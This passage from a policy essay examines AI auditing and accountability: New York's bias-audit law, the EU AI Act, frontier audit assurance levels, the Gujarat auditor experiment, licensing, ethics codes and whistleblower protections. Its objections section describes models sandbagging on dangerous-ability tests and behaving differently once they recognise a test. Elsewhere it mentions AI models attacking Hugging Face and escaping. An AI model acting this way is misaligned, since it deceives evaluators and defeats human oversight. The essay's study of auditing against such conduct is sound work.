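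Opponents of detailed rules can find plenty of support in both laws. New York went through two rounds of rule-making and two postponements before its short law came into force. Wright and colleagues then found 13 distinct audit reports in their sample, none with enough explanation to help an applicant decide whether to apply. One employer posted its audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool. The EU concedes in its own amendments that the Act has caused a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected". That burden might lead some small vendors to give up on useful products.

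The EU postponed the high-risk rules largely because the technical standards were late and many governments hadn't set up their authorities. Companies faced a deadline without knowing exactly how to meet it. The delay is a reason to finish the standards before setting the date, but it doesn't justify abandoning the duties. Lawmakers share the blame with slow officials, because they chose a design that depended on so many standards and 27 national systems.

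New York's law produces documents with little effect partly because it requires little else. The city could require any employer whose tool has an impact ratio below 0.8 to fix it, justify it or stop using it. This would add little paperwork, since the auditor already calculates the ratio. Some employers would adjust their tools until the ratio reached 0.81, but even that would let more women or Black applicants through. A bigger worry is that the threshold would give employers another reason to claim that the law doesn't cover them, so the city would first have to correct the law's definition of what it covers.

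Some rules also need much less preparation than others. The EU adopted its ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent in July 2026, and it took effect on 2 December. Lawmakers had to spell out many exceptions, including ones for medical images and for developers with adequate safeguards. But they could describe the forbidden result directly, which is much harder for a hiring tool that is somewhat unfair.

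## Whether outside auditors can check what companies say

Regulators may lack the staff and expertise to find violations themselves, as New York City's agency did. Outside auditors could do some of this work and answer questions that published documents leave open. For example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have checked whether the company privately assigned the risk tiers missing from its system cards.

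*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why disclosure can't replace outside audits. Some details should stay confidential because they would help thieves or people who want to misuse a model, and many others can only be interpreted by an expert. The paper proposes giving independent experts secure access to private information so that they can publish conclusions others can rely on. Many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably benefit from a law requiring audits. Their case for audits is therefore less convincing than their long list of things audits can miss.

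### How an audit runs

A hypothetical developer promises in its safety framework that biologists will test every new model with its safeguards switched off, and that the company will delay any model that solves more than 60% of a set of laboratory problems.

The auditor and the company first agree on which promises or standards the auditor will check and what would count as a breach. This is easy here because the company named a number. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors also write down their questions and measures before they see any results, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the findings.

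Next, the auditor needs access to the model that the biologists tested, the test logs, the checklist that managers signed before release, and the people who signed it. She repeats a sample of the company's tests and adds some that the company hasn't seen. She also compares dates. If the company released the model on 3 May and the biologists finished testing on 9 May, the company broke its promise, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

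The company reads a draft of the audit report and can correct factual errors, but the auditor decides the conclusions and records any objections. Her report should explain what she examined, what she left out, how confident she is and how she reached her conclusions. The board and sometimes a regulator get the full report, while the public gets a summary. She later checks that the company fixed the problems she found. Her conclusions should lapse when the company makes a major change, since a model's behavior can change within days.

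Outside auditors can't check a company's claims without records. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish transparency from "auditability", which is how far an independent person can check a system against fixed standards. A company that never kept its test logs could have little to show an auditor, even if it welcomed one. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often treat documentation as optional because it takes time and they work on several projects at once. A government could make developers keep these logs well before it requires any audits.

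### Internal and external audits

Verma and colleagues draw on papers that Raji and colleagues published in 2020 and 2022 to compare audits by a company's own staff with audits by outsiders. Internal auditors can examine code and training data while a product is in development, so they have the best chance of preventing harm. But companies rarely publish these auditors' findings, and outsiders have little reason to trust them. External auditors are more credible, but if they arrive after release, a biased hiring tool may already have rejected thousands of people.

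External auditors can have very different relationships with the company they audit. The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, and reported that it was biased against Black defendants. A firm working for the vendor might have had better data but would have had to worry about losing a client. In the EU, some biometric systems need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products.

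A company's own team can test every version of a model, and an external auditor can check a sample of that team's work, which costs less than repeating all of it.

### Auditing a product or a whole company

An auditor who assesses a model correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it happens. A company with a well-protected public chatbot may have an internal model with wider permissions. The company may also loosen a filter or give the chatbot a new tool the week after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still cause harm when it can take many steps with software tools. And if a thief can copy the model's weights, they can run it without the public product's safeguards.

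An audit limited to OpenAI's released products, for instance, could have completely missed the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's models, security, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware matters because training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing power. If a company can account for only 80% of what its machines did last year, it may have trained a model that it hasn't mentioned. It may also not know what its own staff are doing, which would be a separate concern.

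A hiring tool usually needs a narrower audit because most of the harm comes from the tool's own decisions, which New York City's bias audits measure.

### What different kinds of access can show

Anyone can test a public model by asking it questions. If a tester gets it to write working instructions for a weapon, that proves its safeguards can fail. Getting nothing in 5,000 attempts is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work, since the next attempt might use a trick the tester hadn't thought of. The tester also can't tell whether the model lacks the information or refuses to give it.

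A company can give auditors a version of its model without safeguards. If this version answers dangerous questions correctly, the model has the dangerous ability and only the safeguards keep it from users. Auditors can learn more by reading the model's intermediate reasoning, inspecting its internal activity, or training it further to see whether hidden abilities emerge. Evaluators call access "black-box" if they can only enter questions and read the outputs, and "white-box" if they can fully examine the model's inner workings.

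But testing a model cannot show auditors how the company decided to release it. The safety team might have recommended a delay, for example, and a manager might have overruled them or raised the danger threshold just before the release. Auditors would need records and interviews to find this out. Even then, staff may not want to criticise their employer to an outsider, so Brundage and colleagues also want protected channels for whistleblowers.

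According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had no more access than an ordinary user. They typically worked under confidential contracts, examined a model only once, and relied on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Even so, government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems when they tested unreleased models, and the developers fixed those problems before release.

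### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for rating how far readers can trust an audit. They estimated the costs themselves, and the estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; black-box tests of one system and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
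| 2 (moderate) | Months; samples of logs, safety documents, interviews with staff | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
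| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors have to trust the company. At level 1, they take its word for most of what they can't test. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that nobody is deliberately deceiving them. They try to detect such deception only at levels 3 and 4.

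Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment.

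Nobody can yet carry out the audits that could catch a dishonest company. Audits at Levels 1 and 2 are still useful, because honest companies make mistakes and because deceiving an auditor for months takes more effort than leaving a fact out of a system card. Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for most duties under SB 53.

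In December, companies pledged to the White House that they would hire external auditors. Under the pledge as reported, they could give those auditors any of these levels of access, from a login for three weeks to permission to read every internal record.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have needed an audit every year. A certified auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

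But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around two cities and randomly chose about half for the new rules, which ran for two years:

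1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

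The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants under the old rules, and the auditors didn't expect these visits. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had also put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The engineers would have found the same cluster if the plants had been staying just under the limit to save money.

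Across all pollutants, 56% of the engineers' readings at these plants met the standards, while the auditors reported a rate 29 percentage points higher. Under the new rules, that gap shrank by about 80%, to roughly five points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the difference.

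Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings that met the standards barely changed. This is probably because the regulator usually kept its harshest responses for the worst polluters, so plants just over the limit could expect a letter and had less reason to fear an accurate audit. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution slightly above the limit, less than 10% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power, compared with over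 70% when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the engineers started colluding with the auditors. The regulator was convinced enough to approve random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks for its own scheme in 2012. 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study, reports that the regulator put them into effect in January 2015.

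### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The Gujarat auditors were already certified and could be banned for cheating, but these safeguards didn't keep them honest while plants could hire someone more lenient. The same audit firms became more accurate under different rules, which suggests that choosing auditors of good character matters less than removing their reason to please the client.

Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They want contracts in which payment doesn't depend on the findings, but they point out that an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or better access. They also propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company, that people wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that no audit firm depend too heavily on one client. In other industries, a common limit for a single client is 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees.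 An AI audit firm would need at least seven equally large clients to stay under 15%, which is difficult when only a dozen or so companies publish frontier safety frameworks.

A scheme on the Gujarat model would avoid this problem. Each developer would pay into a public fund, and a regulator would choose the developer's auditor from an approved list and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. The number of developers would matter less, since none of them could dismiss an auditor for a bad report. Each assignment should probably last several years, because it takes time to understand a frontier developer. Duflo and colleagues also suggest multi-year assignments for financial audits, where each auditor has to learn the client's books.

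Factory smoke is much easier to measure than the danger from an AI model. The engineers in Gujarat could catch a false reading by taking another one, but two honest AI evaluators might disagree about whether a model's help with a cyberattack was serious. That makes a second team's results harder to interpret, and makes it easier for a biased auditor to slant a judgement without writing anything false. Auditors' independence may therefore matter even more in AI than it did in Gujarat.

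Auditors in a small market might protect their reputations without any of this. Duflo and colleagues found some signs that accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge more. But they add that even very concentrated audit markets in recent American history haven't reliably produced accurate reports. The energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard both had outside auditors before they collapsed.

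### Evaluators who stay inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. An embedded evaluator might notice that a team loosened a filter in April, which an auditor who visited only in March would miss. AB 1, the California bill to widen SB 53, would require embedded evaluators.

Daily contact with the safety team may also make it hard for embedded evaluators to write that the team did a bad job. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are a little more hopeful, since auditors became more honest when their incentives changed. Someone other than the developer would therefore need to pay embedded evaluators, who should probably also move to a different company every few years.

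Even brief access can lead to changes. In an October 2026 review, METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which OpenAI then extended. This is a single case, and OpenAI agreed to the review, so it doesn't show what would happen at a company that didn't want evaluators there.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only people on it can carry out audits covered by the law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes these audits as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software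 Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

These laws mostly cover who may audit. De Boer points out in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that no models are being audited under them yet. A registry should help customers and officials avoid unqualified auditors. But Gujarat also had a list of certified auditors, and the false reports came from people on it. If Californian developers can pick the most lenient registered auditor, registration won't solve the main problem.

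The 2029 date is late for an industry that releases new models every few months, but there may not be enough auditors to start much sooner. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and lawmakers are still learning about the job and its pitfalls, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters article. Brundage and colleagues describe a small pool of experts, many of whom own shares in frontier developers. Excluding every shareholder might leave too few people to do the work. As a compromise, they suggest letting a recent employee handle a narrow technical question under a lead auditor with no stake in the company.

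### Objections to AI audits

A common objection is that nobody has agreed what an AI auditor should check, and Brundage and colleagues concede that no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier models. The engineers in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit, but an AI auditor has no such standard for certifying that a model is "safe". She can still check whether a company did what it promised, which is what many of the disputes described so far were about. But vague promises would leave her little to check, so lawmakers would eventually have to set some minimum criteria.

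Another problem is that a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Evaluators call it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A company could also train its model on the test questions. Auditors in Gujarat faced a simpler version of this problem, because plants knew when an auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day.

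Auditors can keep their test questions private, disguise tests as ordinary work and check the model's internal activity for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. They can also hide a distinctive piece of text in the questions to find out later whether the company trained a model on those questions. None of these methods is certain to work. As models get better at recognising tests, good results become weaker evidence, and auditors should then pay more attention to whether the company's safeguards would contain a model that misbehaved.

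Companies also reasonably worry about trade secrets, since leaked model weights could do a lot of damage. But businesses already show secret information to outsiders. In a merger, for example, a small "clean team" may study a rival's confidential data if its members stay out of decisions where knowing that data could create a conflict. AI auditors could similarly work on the developer's premises and devices. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that protects both the evaluator's and the developer's secrets during a test, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

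If a company still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. This would give companies a reason to grant access. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason not to publish everything, but a fairly weak reason not to let a few people look under strict conditions.

A harder objection to answer is that audits can become a seal of approval. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for a related problem, in which the public believes an audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less. A developer could pay for a three-week test of one model and then advertise itself as an audited company. It could also commission several audits and publish only the most favorable, much as some New York employers paid for bias audits and then declined to post them. A rule could require developers to publish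 a summary of every audit, with the assurance level and main exclusions at the top, though some readers would still notice only that the company had been audited.

Auditors can also trust paperwork too much. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers under time pressure may use AI to write their safety documents, in which case a polished document no longer shows that anyone at the company understands the risks. They propose that the person approving a release should have to explain the safety argument, predict how the system would behave and respond to challenges. They have tried the method on only two scenarios and haven't yet asked anyone the questions. Still, an auditor could easily add a few of them to an interview.

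### Testing the auditors

Duflo and colleagues could tell that auditors were lying because engineers could measure the same smoke. To test AI auditors in a similar way, researchers need faults they already know about. Duflo and colleagues mention Rahman's theoretical proposal, in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could try this with help from a few developers. It might switch off a safeguard in a test version of a model, remove a signature from a release checklist, or replace a bad test result with a good one. Only two or three people at each company would know.

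Suppose the regulator planted 20 such faults in audits by firms the developers had chosen, and 20 in audits by firms it had assigned at random. If the chosen firms reported 8 and the assigned firms 16, that would be strong evidence that audits can work and that developers shouldn't pick their own auditors. If both groups reported 5, governments would have good reason not to rely on audits at this level of access, however independent the auditors were.

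The regulator should also track what happens after auditors report a real fault, such as how many faults the developer fixed before release, how many it fixed later and how often a release had to wait. Pollution fell in Gujarat because the regulator could shut plants down, and the plants that had no reason to fear closure hardly changed. If AI developers fixed only the faults that carried a serious penalty, this would suggest that audits need a strong authority behind them.

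Researchers could check AI audit reports for a pattern found in Gujarat, where auditors' false pollution readings clustered just below the legal limit. If danger scores cluster just below the threshold that would delay a release, and a second team's scores for the same models don't, someone is probably adjusting the results.

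## Whether professional standards can bind the people who build AI

Auditors usually learn about a decision after a company has made it. The people who build a model know earlier, and some of them could delay a bad release by refusing to take part. Doctors and civil engineers have professional rules that support such a refusal. Most people who build AI have no such rules, so if they refuse, the company can give the work to someone else.

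### How a profession controls its members

In the United States, a civil engineer needs a state licence to take responsibility for the design of a bridge. Passing a professional exam is a key step towards getting one, according to the construction magazine ENR. Candidates generally also need a degree and several years of supervised work.

The licence makes the profession's other rules enforceable. Engineering codes put public safety above an employer's wishes, and a state board can suspend or revoke the licence of an engineer who breaks this rule. Doctors face similar discipline, which is one of the differences Mittelstadt found between medicine and AI. Authorities also normally reject bridge plans that lack a licensed engineer's signature and seal.

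Suppose a builder wants to save $2 million by using thinner steel, and the engineer calculates that the bridge might collapse under heavy traffic. She refuses to sign. The builder can dismiss her but still needs an engineer's signature, and the next engineer could lose their licence for signing. Her refusal delays the project and adds to its cost, and it may stop the project.

Computing associations copied part of this system. A 1993 article from the ACM's magazine, reproduced in Kremer's *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, explains that professional associations hoped a code of ethics and an ethics review board would deter bad conduct and persuade the public to let them regulate themselves. But a review board can deter only people who would lose something by being expelled, and programmers don't need to belong to the ACM to work.

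### Why the software engineering exam ended

NCEES, the council that writes American engineering licence exams, first offered one for software engineers in 2013. It had reason to expect some interest. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that ten state licensing boards had written in support, and NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists two IEEE bodies among the exam's developers.

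Only 81 people took the exam in its first five sittings, and 19 registered for April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row, and it withdrew this one after the April 2019 sitting.

One obstacle was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam. IEEE-USA points out that many competent software engineers lack the background for it, and that those who have it can take the computer engineering exam instead. But the main reason was probably that passing brought few benefits. Civil engineers need a licence to sign plans for a bridge, but software engineers can do almost any job in their industry without one.

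The exam's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a compulsory licence would make software safer. It does suggest that most people won't get a voluntary licence, presumably including those whose work most needs checking.

### What reading a code of ethics does

Without licences, computing has relied mostly on codes of ethics. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the best-known code affects developers' decisions.

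The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

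All participants then read 11 vignettes, each describing a dilemma, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Some vignettes came from developers' questions on an online forum and others from an earlier study of business students. In one, participants could either download data onto a personal hard drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests.

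The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions for either students or professionals. In the Volkswagen vignette, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43%) were willing to build the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't (38%).

That result is alarming, but the groups were too small to show that the code does nothing. A standard calculation on the Volkswagen figures gives a 95% confidence interval for the code's effect that runs from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 24. A code that stopped one developer in ten from writing such software would be worth having, and this experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. Some vignettes also left little room for improvement. In one, 32 of the 34 students who hadn't seen the code already preferred to stay late rather than take the data home.

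The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement rather than with no statement at all. McNamara and colleagues also measured only what people thought they would do. In practice, developers might act more bravely than they predicted, or less bravely if a manager were waiting for the release.

Giving people a few minutes to read a code of ethics is a fair test of how well it works when companies just email it to new staff. It doesn't test the effect of studying a code for years, discussing cases with colleagues and seeing someone lose a licence for breaking it. No one seems to have directly replicated the study with software developers. Several studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, but others found no effect.

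Koetz (2025) offers one possible explanation, though the research wasn't about software developers. Where colleagues behave unethically, rules don't work unless the company punishes people for breaking them. Punishment can also backfire when the rules are unwritten or don't exist. If this applies to AI companies, they would need both a clear code of conduct and penalties for breaking it.

McNamara and colleagues also found a hopeful sign: none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked about news stories would build the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. The researchers didn't choose who knew about the scandal, so students who follow the news may just be more careful. Still, courses could easily test whether teaching real cases works better than teaching principles.

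A code also needs to be specific enough for an employee to use in an argument with a manager. To make a principle of equality specific, CSET suggests requiring facial recognition training data to include a meaningful cross-section of people by sex and race. An engineer could point to that rule when the data break it, which would give her much more to rely on than an instruction to "be fair."

### Standards for organisations

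Technical standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which people sometimes also call professional standards, apply to organisations or products rather than to individual engineers, who can't lose the right to work for breaking one.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage AI. A company seeking certification must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check its own work and correct problems. An outside certification body then examines its records and interviews staff. If the company's management system meets the standard, the body certifies that system.

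An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't establish that any particular model is safe. The company decides how much risk to accept and can limit the certificate to some of its products. The hiring-software vendor whose tool let women through at 60% of the men's rate for supervisor jobs could probably still get a certificate if it had a procedure for measuring bias, recorded the 60% and had a manager formally accept it. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and the standard didn't prevent it from dropping its general commitment to pause a year later.

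The IEEE 7000 series deals more directly with ethics. IEEE 7000 describes a process for identifying the values of people affected by a system and turning them into design requirements. A company can follow the process faithfully and still give privacy less weight than its users would like. IEEE 7001 is easier to check because it defines levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. But a system could reach a high level and still be dangerous, like Weller's transparent car.

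These two standards help a company that wants to behave well but is disorganised, and they leave records that an auditor can use later. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and they don't give engineers the power to block a release.

### When an employee reports a danger

Some software engineers at Volkswagen objected to their managers about the cheating software, but they didn't go to the authorities. McNamara and colleagues cite an estimate that the excess pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States. A professional code can say that an engineer in this position should report the software, but whether they keep their job afterwards depends mainly on whistleblower law.

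SB 53 added to California's existing whistleblower protections. It gives the most protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The table combines the protections in SB 53 and the older law, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* interprets them.

| Who reports | What they can report | Protection from retaliation |
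|---|---|---|
| Covered employees | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law | Yes |
| Other employees | A violation of the law, including SB 53 | Yes, under the older law |
| Contractors and outside evaluators | Nothing specified | Generally none |
| Anyone who goes to the press or posts online | Nothing specified | Not explicitly |

Covered employees can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to those who use it, and normally inform directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps employees, who rarely have documents that show a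 manager's motives.

The protection has serious gaps. LawAI worries that people won't report a danger if they can't tell whether it passes the act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is too little to deter a frontier developer, so deterrence depends on employees' own lawsuits. It is unclear what employees could win. LawAI expects successful employees to get damages, while Tech Policy Press criticises the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages.

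Early drafts of SB 53 covered any employee, contractor, board member or company officer. The San Francisco Public Press reports that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed this group. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and companies use them to attack and test models, so the amendment excluded some of the people most likely to find a fault.

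Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, saying that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. This is a reasonable argument for limiting what people can publish. It is a weaker argument against protecting a contractor who reports confidentially to the attorney general, since the secret would stay with the state.

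SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. The employee needn't prove that the disaster would have happened. The San Francisco Public Press goes too far when it says, in a comparison of whistleblower laws, that SB 53 doesn't protect people who report before harm occurs.

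New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" and sets no minimum number of deaths. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, takes a similar approach. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and people fired for reporting could get their jobs back with double the lost pay. The bill would close several of California's gaps, but Congress was still deadlocked on AI at the end of September 2026.

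### What resigning achieved in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (2026).

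SB 53 would probably have given Coxon little protection. His job was to make models more capable, so he may not have counted as a covered employee, and the act doesn't explicitly protect anyone's public posts. His central complaint was also about the race between companies, which is hard to describe as a violation of a particular rule.

The resignation did bring out information. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence. The 10% figure is a personal estimate, but the admission about the plan is useful, and no disclosure law had produced it.

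Changes in what the companies did are harder to find. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Anthropic pointed to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and OpenAI declined to comment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and published an essay on pacing AI development. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training. He might have published the essay even without the resignation, since escapes by AI models that summer had already increased the pressure on companies.

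OpenAI had also lost several senior people that summer, including its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and a former leader of its safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). These departures weren't necessarily protests. But Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, had said in March that she was resigning on "principle" over how OpenAI handled its partnership with the Pentagon, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports.

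When safety staff leave, the company decides what happens to their work. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both of its leaders left, and its AGI Readiness team that October when Miles Brundage resigned, according to The Next Web. OpenAI might have closed these teams anyway, and the leaders may have left partly because they expected this. But nothing obliged the company to replace them. Brundage later became the lead author of the proposal for frontier audits, so leaving can free people to work on safeguards elsewhere.

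Firing an engineer who refuses to sign plans for a bridge doesn't solve the builder's problem, but Coxon's departure left Anthropic with only a vacancy to fill. A professional body could have made a difference if it had the power to investigate the complaint, and if anyone who took over the work risked a penalty for ignoring a known danger. It would also have needed a standard to apply, and no profession has agreed on how fast a company may safely improve its models. Professional discipline would work better for narrower disputes, such as a manager telling an evaluator to approve a test that nobody ran.

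Employees also need to be able to speak after they leave. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Senate in 2024 that staff who wouldn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company could lose all their equity. OpenAI abandoned the practice that year after it became public. If it had continued, only people willing to give up a great deal of money could have warned anyone.

### The case against licensing developers

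Requiring a licence for everyone who builds AI would keep out some capable people. Many AI researchers trained in physics or mathematics, or taught themselves, and an exam modelled on engineering would fail some of them for reasons unrelated to safety. Large companies could pay for their staff to prepare, while a start-up or a volunteer might give up. People who already had licences would also have a reason to make the exam harder. In 1999 the ACM opposed licensing software engineers, calling it premature and unlikely to solve problems of software quality and reliability.

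It is also unclear what the exam would contain. ENR reports that NCEES usually updates its civil engineering exams every five to seven years, after surveying practitioners on what people need to know. On that schedule, an AI exam written in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, might not be updated until 2028. Practitioners also disagree about basic questions, such as whether any current test can show that a model is safe. A licence might therefore lead the public to believe that its holders know things that nobody knows.

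Many people share responsibility for an AI system. One team at a frontier developer may collect the training data, another may train the model, and a third may connect it to the internet. Each team can do its own part competently and still contribute to a dangerous product. Hagendorff warns that this diffusion of responsibility can lead people to detach themselves from moral obligations. A disciplinary board would also struggle to decide whose licence to take away.

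Many American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, so people without licences design many of the country's cars and aircraft. Regulators focus on the product instead, and flying is very safe. I think this is the strongest argument against a general licence for AI developers.

### Licensing the people who sign

A narrower proposal is to license only auditors, or a few officers who take personal responsibility for a release. A developer with 3,000 technical staff might then need five licensed people. Finance has a precedent for this kind of personal responsibility. Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of every American listed company have had to certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

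An AI safety officer could certify that the company ran every test its framework promised, that she had seen the results, and that the model met the company's own threshold for release. This would avoid much of the problem of unsettled knowledge, because she wouldn't have to certify that the model was safe. It would also make responsibility less diffuse. If OpenAI had needed such a signature for GPT-6 Astra, one named person would have had to state whether the company had assigned the missing risk tiers. An examiner could ask candidates to explain a safety argument and predict how a system would behave, using the kind of questions Barrett and colleagues propose.

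California's planned registry of auditors could become the basis for licensing them if the state can remove those who file false reports. Gujarat's experience suggests that the threat of removal won't be enough while developers choose and pay their auditors.

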